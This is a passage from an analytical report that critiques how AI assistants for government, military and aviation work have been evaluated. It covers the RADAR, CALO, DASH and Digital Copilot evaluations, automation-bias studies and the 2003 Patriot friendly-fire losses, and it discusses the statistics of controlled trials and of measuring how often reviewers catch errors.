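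The two sets of figures for year 2 disagree, and Freed and colleagues do not explain why. The project ran several rounds of tests that year, so the figures may come from different rounds. The scores for learning RADAR are almost identical, but the score for ordinary tools is 0.105 lower in the later paper. On the later paper's figures, learning accounted for only about half of RADAR's total gain over ordinary tools (0.121 of 0.228), and RADAR helped considerably even before it had learned anything. Learning RADAR scored higher than non-learning RADAR every time, but the benefit of the non-learning version differs between the papers.

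In the last test, one group used the full version of learning RADAR, and another used it without the component that suggests an order for the tasks, which had learned from experts doing the same job. The average score was 0.754 with the component and 0.706 without it. The component helped the weakest participants most. With it, the standard deviation was 44% lower and the few very low scores disappeared. An agency may care more about this than about the average, since its worst-handled cases usually cause the most harm. But the published comparison has no group with ordinary tools, so it doesn't show how much better the final RADAR was than Outlook.

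Testing every combination of components would be informative, but it soon becomes too expensive. Five components that can each be on or off make 32 versions, so a study with 30 people per version needs 960 people.

The US Navy adopted RADAR's message-sorting technology for maintenance reports on the F/A-18 fighter after a test on more than 6,500 reports. Freed and colleagues give F1 scores of 0.84 for identifying the kind of task and 0.72 for its priority, and say this performance seemed likely to make report handling more efficient. That may well be right, but it is a prediction from the software's outputs, and the three-group test was meant to replace such predictions.

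### CALO's question test

CALO, the other PAL assistant, had a very different yearly test. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the test worked for PTIME, CALO's meeting scheduler. PTIME typically offered its user ten possible schedules and learned the user's preferences from the one they picked.

An independent evaluator wrote about 60 question templates on time management and showed them to CALO's developers. One template was a request to rank several time slots by how well they suited a particular meeting. Participants then used CALO for a week, doing realistic work in a dedicated room. Afterwards the evaluator chose nine of the templates (eleven the following year) and filled in each one three ways with details from that week. Two versions of CALO answered the resulting questions, one with what it had learned during the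 week and one without. Each answer received a score from 0 to 4.

The best time for a meeting is partly a matter of opinion, so the test needed a human oracle. An arbitrator looked at everyone's calendars and preferences, asked them questions if necessary, and decided on the correct ranking. A formula then compared CALO's ranking with the arbitrator's. It used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of times and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

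tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

score = 2 × (tau + 1)

A ranking of five times contains ten pairs. If CALO ordered eight of them correctly, tau was 0.6 and the score was 3.2. A random ranking has an average tau of 0, so a version of CALO with no knowledge would average 2 points out of 4. This left less room for learning to raise the score.

Multiple-choice questions had a similar fault. Suppose the evaluator asks a question with two possible answers, A and B, in three forms. A version that always answers A gets exactly two right with probability 3/8 and all three right with probability 1/8, so it scores at least 67% half the time. Berry and colleagues point out that a score of 67% was higher than the target for the version that had learned.

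They name other problems. The evaluator judged each question's difficulty by what a human office assistant would find hard, which can differ from what software finds hard. Other parts of CALO used so much memory that the whole system became slow. This mattered because a learning test depends on the rest of the system working well enough for people to generate data. The participants came from the developers' own institution, for legal reasons.

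Even if run flawlessly, this test could establish only that CALO had learned something, because it compared two versions of the software and scored their answers. It had no group using an ordinary calendar, and nobody measured whether participants' meetings were better arranged. In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, a short retrospective, PTIME developer Yorke-Smith (2018) concedes that the evaluation paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. He writes that most of the team had trained to run laboratory experiments, while some effects on users' behaviour appear only in real use.

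Assistants are also difficult to test in real use. RADAR's developers considered testing it on people's actual e-mail, but Faulring and colleagues explain that workloads differ too much between people for a fair comparison, and that the senders also have a right to privacy. An agency could sensibly start with a controlled test to find out whether the assistant can help at all, then run a longer trial in real offices to see whether it helps in everyday work.

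### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools for battle management in two-week sprints since April 2025. In the first sprint, the Air Force found that new tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

The second sprint, in July 2025, had a design closer to RADAR's. Developers watched crews match weapons to targets by hand, built tools for them, and then compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, but does not give the number of operators or the accuracy of either group. It adds that changing one algorithm would have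 raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is useful to the developers, but the change was identified after the test, so it needs to be tested on new problems.

Two of the suppliers each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It is doubtful that so many solutions help anyone. If 70% were valid, each problem would still come with 90 invalid ones, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes to check them all. The relevant measure is the time from when a problem arrives to when someone reaches a sound decision, including the time spent checking.

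In the third sprint, DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of people's. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons why the gap may be smaller in practice. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked without their usual classified networks and data. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had converted the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" that the tool took to produce a plan presumably excludes this preparation.

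Picking the best of several tools also exaggerates its quality. Suppose that all seven tools really produced valid plans 85% of the time, and that the evaluators scored 30 plans from each. Chance alone would lift the best score to about 93% on average. The accounts of DASH 3 do not give the number of plans scored, so it is hard to tell how much of the 97% is luck. Evaluators can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the best tool on one set of problems and measuring it on another.

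The speed advantage also applies only to generating courses of action, which in the Air Force's model is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 steps took 41 minutes, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process from 60 minutes to 42, a saving of 30%. One of the operators told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions", and Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

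In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for three steps of the process in a larger experiment called MASH. A captain quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now do five or six with the tool. But the team had also had a week's practice by then. Developers had also changed the software in response to the operators' comments, so it may have suited these operators better than it would suit others. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that he could report only initial trends (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

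The Air Force could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the tool and half without it, then swapping them. Each crew's results with the tool could be compared with its own results without it, and practice would benefit both conditions equally. The crews would need different problems of similar difficulty before and after the swap. Crews that use the tool first may also apply good ideas from it when they later work manually, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

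The next sprint, in July 2026, included runs with and without the suppliers' tools. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that suppliers and operators could see measurements from each trial live. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but it makes the later trials weaker evidence, because suppliers and operators have had a chance to adjust to the measure. The Air Force's researchers also analysed the operators' workload and said the results supported the idea that good tools free up mental capacity. Henley gives no figures for workload or performance.

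The sprints are good evidence that software can propose plans much faster than people can, but much weaker evidence that crews make better decisions with it. RADAR's evaluators tested a far less important job, yet they published group sizes, averages and the weights in their score, and they did not tell the panel grading the briefings which tools each writer had used. The Air Force could publish the same details and blind its judges of battle plans in the same way without revealing secrets, because the sprints are unclassified.

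### Trials in civil offices

The Colorado trial is the best civil counterpart because it compared officials with and without the assistant at the same time, on the same kind of cases. RADAR compared spring with autumn, and MASH compared the second week with the first. These comparisons are more like Colorado's misleading comparison with past work, although nobody knows whether the difference in timing changed RADAR's or MASH's results.

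Officials' work in Colorado may have become more alike, much as the spread of scores narrowed in the last RADAR test. Consistency has some value in a benefits office, since two claimants with the same circumstances should get the same treatment. But it is only an improvement if the work converges on good practice. The average score in RADAR rose as the spread narrowed, whereas quality in Colorado did not improve.

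In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers with the most accurate chatbot still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. An agency that used the chatbot's own accuracy to predict theirs would have set its estimate far too high.

A finding of "no improvement" tells an office little if the trial was too small to detect one. Suppose an office decides 80% of its cases correctly and would buy an assistant that raised this to 85%. For percentages, the rule of thumb for group size is n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d², where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With p = 0.825 and d = 0.05, each group needs about 920 cases, and more if the same few officials decide many of them. A pilot with 50 cases in each group would probably miss the improvement.

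Many agencies could run a proper comparison at little extra cost. They rarely have enough licences or trainers to give every office a new assistant on the same day, so some offices have to wait. If the agency draws lots for the order, the waiting offices become a fair control group. If the assistant learns, the agency could also pick half of the offices that have it at random and clear its memory there each night.

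## Estimating safety before there is a record of use

Comparing people with and without an assistant works when the outcome is common enough to count, but aircraft accidents are too rare. Suppose one flight in 20,000 ends in an accident, and an assistant would cut that rate by 40%. By the rule of thumb for percentages, a trial would need about 1.6 million flights with the assistant and as many without it. Nobody has yet flown with the assistant, so accident records can't show its effect either, and the developer has to calculate the benefit instead.

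The non-profit MITRE had this problem with Digital Copilot, a tablet-based spoken assistant for solo pilots. According to Aviation Today (2017), it infers the pilot's intent from the aircraft's altitude, speed and direction, so it can offer a radio frequency or a weather warning unprompted. It also reads checklists aloud. The developers deliberately left decisions to the pilot. AIN's *Digital Copilot Designed To Improve Single-pilot Safety* (2016) explains that the assistant calls out how much runway remains during takeoff but never advises the pilot to abort.

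Flying alone seems to be more dangerous than flying with a crew. *R&D on Single-Pilot Cockpit Safety Tools and Decision Aids* (Helleberg, 2019) puts the accident rate of single-pilot flights at about three times that of crewed flights, and the fatal accident rate at about 13 times. But solo and crewed flights may differ in their pilots' training and their aircraft, so these ratios don't show how much a second pilot, or a tablet, improves safety.

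### From flight phases to pilot errors

*Quantifying the Safety Benefits of a Digital Copilot in General Aviation* (Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2018) estimated how many accidents the assistant would prevent in general aviation, which is roughly all flying other than airline and military flying. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which works out the sequences of events that can lead to an accident and combines their probabilities. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical plants (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025).

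The researchers first drew eight event trees, one for each phase of a flight from taxiing out to taxiing in. An event tree follows an activity forwards and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail, so each path ends either safely or in an accident. A fault tree works backwards from one failed safeguard to the combinations of basic events that could have caused it. The 30 fault trees contain 38 possible pilot errors and 12 facts about the world, such as bad weather at the destination.

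For instance, a pilot has to make two errors to run off the end of a runway during takeoff, first failing to ensure that enough runway remains and then failing to abandon the takeoff.

Burns and colleagues estimated the probability of each error using human reliability analysis, which multiplies a base rate for the type of task by factors for the circumstances. They sorted the 38 errors into three types, covering reasoning and planning, following rules, and practised physical skills. Four experts then rated each task for stress, complexity and available time. For example, extreme stress multiplies the probability of an error by 5, and barely adequate time multiplies it by 10.

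The researchers took most of these multipliers from SPAR-H, a method for nuclear power stations, but worked out the base rates from aviation accidents. They divided five years of accident records into 14 categories, such as takeoff overruns and fuel mismanagement, and wrote an equation for the frequency of each category, with one base rate as the unknown. After solving all 14, they averaged the base rates for each type of task, which gave 3 errors in 10,000 for reasoning, 1.5 in a million for rules and 2.5 in 10 million for physical skills.

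Both errors behind a takeoff overrun are errors of reasoning, with combined multipliers of 4 and 5, so their probabilities are 0.0012 and 0.0015. If the errors are independent, both occur in about 1.8 takeoffs per million.

The base rates can't be ordinary error rates. Under the model, a pilot taxiing to the runway takes a wrong route on only about three flights in a million, which is surely far too few. SPAR-H, by comparison, starts from one error in a thousand for routine control-room actions. The researchers derived their rates from accidents, so the rates mostly reflect errors that led to accidents and leave out the many that pilots notice and correct. An assistant might mainly prevent errors that pilots would have caught anyway, in which case accidents would fall by less than errors.

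### From workload to error

The next step was to estimate how the assistant would change these probabilities. Burns and colleagues assumed that it prevents errors by reducing the pilot's workload, W. They also assumed that as workload rises, the probability of failure, P, rises at a rate proportional to both P and the remaining chance of success:

dP/dW = ω × P × (1 − P)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. When P is small, as it is for pilots' errors, the curve is almost exactly an exponential, and its steepness is the only number left to find. The researchers chose the steepness that best matched the experts' multipliers, which gave:

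P' = P × e^(−0.56 × ΔW)

P' is the probability of an error with the assistant, and ΔW is the drop in workload on a scale from 0 to 20. Each point of reduced workload makes an error 43% less likely.

To measure ΔW, the researchers e-mailed a spreadsheet to 26 pilots, none of whom worked for MITRE or the government. The pilots read a detailed briefing on the assistant, then rated the workload of all 38 tasks with their usual flight app. They rated 19 of the tasks again as if the app included Digital Copilot. This took about an hour in total. The ratings fell by 2.2 points on average, and e^(−0.56 × 2.2) is about 0.29, so a typical error became 0.29 times as likely.

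For abandoning a takeoff, the multiplier was 0.27, which lowers the expected rate of takeoff overruns from 1.8 to about 0.5 per million.

### The predicted saving

Burns and colleagues put the new probabilities into the trees and predicted 40% fewer accidents and 66% fewer fatal ones if every pilot adopted the assistant. Fatal accidents fall further partly because the assistant helps pilots avoid bad weather. The prediction covers only accidents involving pilot error, which make up a little over 70% of the total, so the 40% reduction amounts to slightly under 30% of all accidents. If only half of pilots adopted the assistant, and they were typical of the rest, the reduction would be half as large.

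The researchers repeated the calculation with other summaries of the 26 ratings for each task:

| Predicted fall | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pilot-error accidents | 10% | 39% | 40% | 49% |
| Fatal ones only | 25% | 64% | 66% | 77% |

The lower-quartile result matters most because it shows that less enthusiastic but ordinary pilots would have cut the predicted benefit to a quarter. Burns and colleagues describe the agreement between pilots as excellent, with a score of 0.85 out of 1, but don't specify whether this score applies to one pilot's ratings or to the average of all 26. If it applies to the average, the score for a single pilot would be only about 0.18, which would fit the wide gap between the quartiles.

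The model also ranks the 38 errors by how much the accident rate would fall if pilots never made them. The most important is losing control during landing, and an assistant that only talks cannot help with that. The workload ratings fell most for following a taxi route, but errors there cause so few accidents that the researchers expected mainly a gain in efficiency. An agency could use such a ranking to decide which features to build next, though developers may have other priorities. According to MITRE, the flight-app company ForeFlight has released a version of the taxi-routing feature.

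### Rating a briefing

The pilots rated the assistant from a description rather than from use. Burns and colleagues regard the ratings as the main limitation of their work, and say the pilots may have overestimated the benefits through wishful thinking or underestimated them through inexperience. They argue that the ranking of errors is more reliable than the totals because the same bias would presumably affect every task.

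The ratings for fuel give a reason to doubt this. Digital Copilot reminds pilots to switch tanks if they have asked it to, but it does not monitor fuel or warn that it is running low. Yet fuel mismanagement is among the three categories with the largest predicted falls in accidents. This is probably because the spreadsheet grouped fuel with managing the aircraft's systems and keeping control en route, where the assistant warns of a slowly steepening bank. Pilots gave the whole group one rating, which made errors 0.45 times as likely, and the model applied that figure to fuel accidents too.

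The only feature listed for two almost identical errors, losing control in bad weather en route and at the destination, is the same warning about banking. Pilots' ratings imply that the warning makes the first error 0.28 times as likely and the second 0.42 times as likely. Pilots may have had a reason to rate the two differently, but the ratings differ by only 0.7 points on the 20-point scale. Because the formula is exponential, a small difference in ratings produces a large difference in predicted safety.

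### Where the exponent came from

The estimate depends as much on the number 0.56 as on the ratings. If that number were half as large, an average drop in workload would make errors 0.54 times as likely, instead of 0.29 times.

The researchers fitted the curve to only six points, because the experts' ratings produced only six combined multipliers: 1, 2, 4, 5, 40 and 50. None is below 1, so no data support the curve for tasks that are easier than normal. The points also compare different tasks, such as a routine climb and a sudden collision hazard. The formula has to predict how errors change when a new tool makes the same task easier, and nobody had measured that.

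The multipliers come mostly from nuclear control rooms. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces them to an older handbook of human error. The multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time comes from operators who have 20 minutes to diagnose a fault instead of 30, whereas pilots often have seconds. The multipliers for complexity come from the number of alarms that sound at once. The developers of SPAR-H used judgement to match the handbook's entries to their own categories. Boring and Blackman also warn that the factors may not combine by multiplication.

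SPAR-H has a separate factor for equipment design, whose best rating halves the probability of an error. Burns and colleagues had used that factor in an earlier study but found it too coarse. Their replacement cuts the probability by more than half for 18 of the 19 tasks. The old factor may have reduced the probability too little, but no accident data support the larger reductions.

Predictions from human reliability analysis have a mixed record when compared with observed performance. In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared the predictions of 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 real control-room crews in a Norwegian simulator. All 14 crews found and isolated a ruptured steam generator in the standard scenario, but seven failed when some radiation indicators were also broken. Estimates for the same error differed widely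 between methods. Some teams of analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks wrongly. MITRE's baseline is better supported than those predictions because it draws on real accidents, but MITRE's estimate of the assistant's effect has no such support.

### A good fit to old accidents

Without Digital Copilot, the model gives 767 accidents a year, compared with 734 in the records. This match is weak evidence for the model because the researchers set the base rates using the same records. It still offers some support, since three base rates reproduce 14 categories to within about 20% each. A better check would be to set the rates using four years of accidents and predict the fifth. Even a perfect prediction would validate only the model of flying without Digital Copilot.

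Burns and colleagues also report that the predicted fall in accidents is statistically significant, with p below 0.001. Their test compared the prediction with ordinary year-to-year variation in accidents, so it shows that a fall of 40% would stand out from that variation if it happened. The test does not account for the uncertainty in the ratings and the exponent, which is much larger.

### Errors that the assistant adds

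The fault trees contain only pilots' errors and facts about the world, so they have no branch for the assistant's errors, such as a false alert, a missed alert or a wrong radio frequency. They also leave out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A pilot who stops checking has less to do, which the formula counts as an improvement in safety. Pilots could have allowed for distracting alerts by rating the workload higher, but the researchers concede that some may not have thought of the drawbacks.

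Takeoff overruns show how much this omission could matter. With the assistant, a pilot is 0.27 times as likely to continue a takeoff that should be stopped. However, pilots could come to rely on its callouts and take less care to ensure that they have enough runway. If takeoffs without enough runway rose from 0.12% of all takeoffs to about 0.44%, the whole benefit would disappear. A test limited to aborted takeoffs would not detect the change.

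Testers can at least measure how often an assistant itself is wrong. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. The best model finished the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of runs, and did so all three times in 53.4% of tasks. The models operated the controls, with no handbook text or checklist, so these figures don't apply to Digital Copilot. But a developer could test its own assistant in a similar way and add the result to the fault trees as another basic event.

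### What the simulator and flight tests added

Pilots had tried Digital Copilot before the 2018 analysis. In the simulator, they flew once to get to know it and again to judge whether it reduced their workload. MITRE also tested it in a Cessna 172. AIN reports that the simulator pilots were "overwhelmingly positive", but that no particular feature had yet shown a clear safety benefit. The tests established that the assistant works in a cockpit and that pilots like it. The 2018 analysis nevertheless relied on expected workload and left ratings from simulated flights to future research. In 2019, Helleberg still described the finding as a "potential to decrease workload".

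The trade press was less careful. Avionics News (2023) called the safety benefits "obvious" and "confirmed by MITRE studies", and cited the 2018 analysis.

A newer project has a better design for the missing step. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes an assistant that searches manuals and checklists during an emergency. Twenty-four test pilots flew a Learjet through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without, while researchers measured their workload, decisions and diagnoses. The team used a simulator for failures too dangerous to stage in real flight. Accidents are rare, but every simulated flight can include an emergency that most pilots never meet. Researchers can then measure how often pilots handle the emergency wrongly and use accident and maintenance records to estimate how often it arises. Multiplying the two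 still requires a model, but one that uses observed behaviour instead of the workload formula.

A handful of flights is too few to establish that an AI co-pilot is safe. The European project DARWIN tested its AI co-pilot in four flights with simulated emergencies, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. Even if the co-pilot had not failed in any of them, its true failure rate could be as high as 53% per flight, at 95% confidence.

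### When the assistant changes

MITRE's method works reasonably well for a planned change to a fixed assistant. If Digital Copilot gained a fuel monitor, pilots could rate the affected tasks again and the researchers could rerun the calculation. Most of the trees would stay the same because they describe flying, regardless of which software the pilot uses.

It is harder to estimate the safety of an assistant that learns or runs on a language model, because no briefing can list everything it will do. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers usually estimate a system's failure rate by breaking it into parts and combining the parts' failure rates, which they can't do with a neural network. Retraining or a new release can also change the failure rate. The Stanford team built a new version of its assistant, which can speak and see, while still analysing the flights with the old one.

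For general-purpose AI, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend written assumptions and broad bands of probability, such as powers of ten, rather than precise figures. This is more honest when data are scarce, and it may be enough to identify an unacceptable danger. But the 40% cut in accidents that MITRE predicted is much smaller than a factor of ten, so an estimate this coarse could not distinguish it from no benefit.

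## Testing whether users rely on the assistant correctly

MITRE's fault trees had no branch for pilots who stop checking. Many arguments for assistants depend on users continuing to check. A supplier admits that the software makes mistakes but says an official has to approve each output, as government rules often require. That official is a safeguard only if they catch errors, and an agency has to test them to know whether they do. According to ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop about testing military AI, standard practice concentrates on the technology and treats its interaction with people as an afterthought.

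### How a better assistant can make the work worse

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Trust is calibrated if users rely on the assistant about as much as its reliability on each kind of task justifies. For example, if the assistant quotes accurately but calculates badly, a caseworker might accept its quotations at a glance but redo its sums.

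*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. People commit an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software raised no alert. Relying too little on software can be just as deadly. According to the paper, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

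A simple formula combines the two kinds of mistake:

joint accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the assistant's accuracy, r is the share of its right advice that users wrongly reject, and c is the share of its wrong advice that they catch and correct. Suppose a is 0.90, r is 0.02 and c is 0.50. The joint accuracy of users and assistant is then 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 93.2%. The supplier then raises a to 0.94. Users see fewer mistakes, so they check less, and c falls to 0.10. Joint accuracy falls slightly, to 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 92.7%, even though the assistant's own accuracy has risen by four points.

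These numbers are invented, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The catch rate can also fall while users stay as careful as before. If ten outputs in 100 are wrong, five absurdly and five plausibly, and users catch only the absurd ones, they catch half the errors. If a new version eliminates four of the absurd errors, users catch only one error in six. Joint accuracy is 93.1%, practically the same as before, because users were already catching the errors that the developers fixed.

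A reviewer improves on the assistant's accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ar, where a is the assistant's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If the assistant is right 99% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer has to reject fewer than about one correct output in 200. The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a needless rejection may only delay a case by an hour, while an accepted error may cause somebody to lose their benefits. An agency can weight the two mistakes differently, but it still has to measure r and c.

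### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shows what can happen when nobody measures c. Patriot tracks objects in the air and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In the 2003 Iraq war, it was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, concludes that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

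The inquiry found many contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

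The crew's check was also much weaker than it looked. The missing reply was one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, so when the crew asked again and heard nothing, they were mostly repeating a test the software had already run. A reviewer who has only the assistant's information will tend to make the same mistakes.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but the training did not focus on recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence reported that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but ten seconds would hardly be enough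 for any independent check.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, two of which were friendly aircraft. This count includes only the times crews fired, so it excludes any false alarms that other crews caught.

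The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about ten false missiles and nine real ones. Trusting the software makes sense under heavy missile attack, when most alarms are real and there is no time to think. Crews have much less reason to trust the same software, with the same error rate, when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

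Hawley reports that the Army knew from a series of operational tests that Patriot misclassified targets. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they did. Hawley avoids putting too much blame on the crews, who did what their training and their organisation's culture had taught them. Patriot had become more automatic over the years, and the crews' job had changed from operating it to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of rote drills.

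A software upgrade followed, and the Army tested it with real crews in 2006. Simulated friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Testers again treated the operators' performance as secondary and thought questionnaires could mostly cover it. Hawley objects that operators new to a function often don't know what they are missing. These problems were largely ignored in the request to release the upgrade.

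### Planting errors and counting catches

Testers can measure c directly by planting errors. They take cases with known answers, replace some of the assistant's correct outputs with mistakes it might plausibly make, and record what users do. Then c is the share of planted errors that users correct, and r is the share of correct outputs that they change to wrong answers.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, so both r and c were about 0.20. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3%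 and 45.5% correctly. Their catch rate was more than double that of the inexperienced group, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

Experts sometimes do better. In the randomised trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists caught most of a language model's fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with its help than without it. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, but that figure leaves out any they missed. Testers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves, so that they know how many there are.

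Estimating c to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors. If the assistant is normally wrong 5% of the time, a realistic test therefore needs 2,000 outputs. Making 30% of the outputs wrong, as Dratsch and colleagues did, saves time, but users who keep finding mistakes become more suspicious, so the test will probably overestimate how many they catch at work. It is better to give many users a few planted errors each over several weeks. In a live office, someone also has to stop any planted error that users miss from reaching a client.

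Errors of omission need separate test cases in which the assistant fails to give a necessary warning, because tests that only insert bad advice will miss these errors.

The choice of denominator can make over-reliance look rare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. The study reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI's advice was right. But more than half of the 67 changes were from a right answer to a wrong one, so in this study changing an answer to agree with the AI did more harm than good. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger, so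 testers should record the size of errors as well as their number.

Approval rates are much easier to collect, since the software can log them, but they are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 98% of outputs may be catching every error of an assistant that is right 98% of the time, or only a fifth of the errors of one that is right 90% of the time. Richard and colleagues note that approvals rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording each rejection with its reason. An agency could then have an expert check a sample of rejections to see whether staff are finding real errors or just rewording sentences they dislike.

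When an assistant's output takes effect quickly, testers can introduce a fault at a known moment and record when the user notices it, when they intervene, and when it would have become too late. Richard and colleagues report that in studies of people supervising remote vehicles and several machines at once, the time available was consistently among the best predictors of whether people took over successfully, and it often mattered more than experience. More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people recover less well when it fails because they first have to work out what is going on.

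The catch rate also depends on the reviewer's workload. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check an output properly and catches 80% of errors when she does. She can check 20 outputs an hour. If she receives 60, she can properly check only a third of them, so c drops to about 0.27 even if she never gets tired, and the log will still contain 60 approvals. Testers should therefore repeat the test at several workloads and report the highest one at which people still catch enough errors. If an agency later doubles the number of outputs per reviewer, it changes the safeguard even if the software stays the same.

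### Aircraft silhouettes and persuasive chatbots

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

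People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore make people more trusting. But the researchers did not assign backgrounds at random, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

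The difference is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. The cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this gap but could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

The study's figures for under-reliance are less useful. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the analysis seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those where participants already agreed with it. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the public should have had about 1,560 easy rounds with advice. The analysis contains 1,592 for that group. Many of the supposed rejections therefore probably came from people who had been right from the start.

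Language models can also converse with users, which gives users more to judge but also more that could persuade them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether it could persuade people in the fifth.

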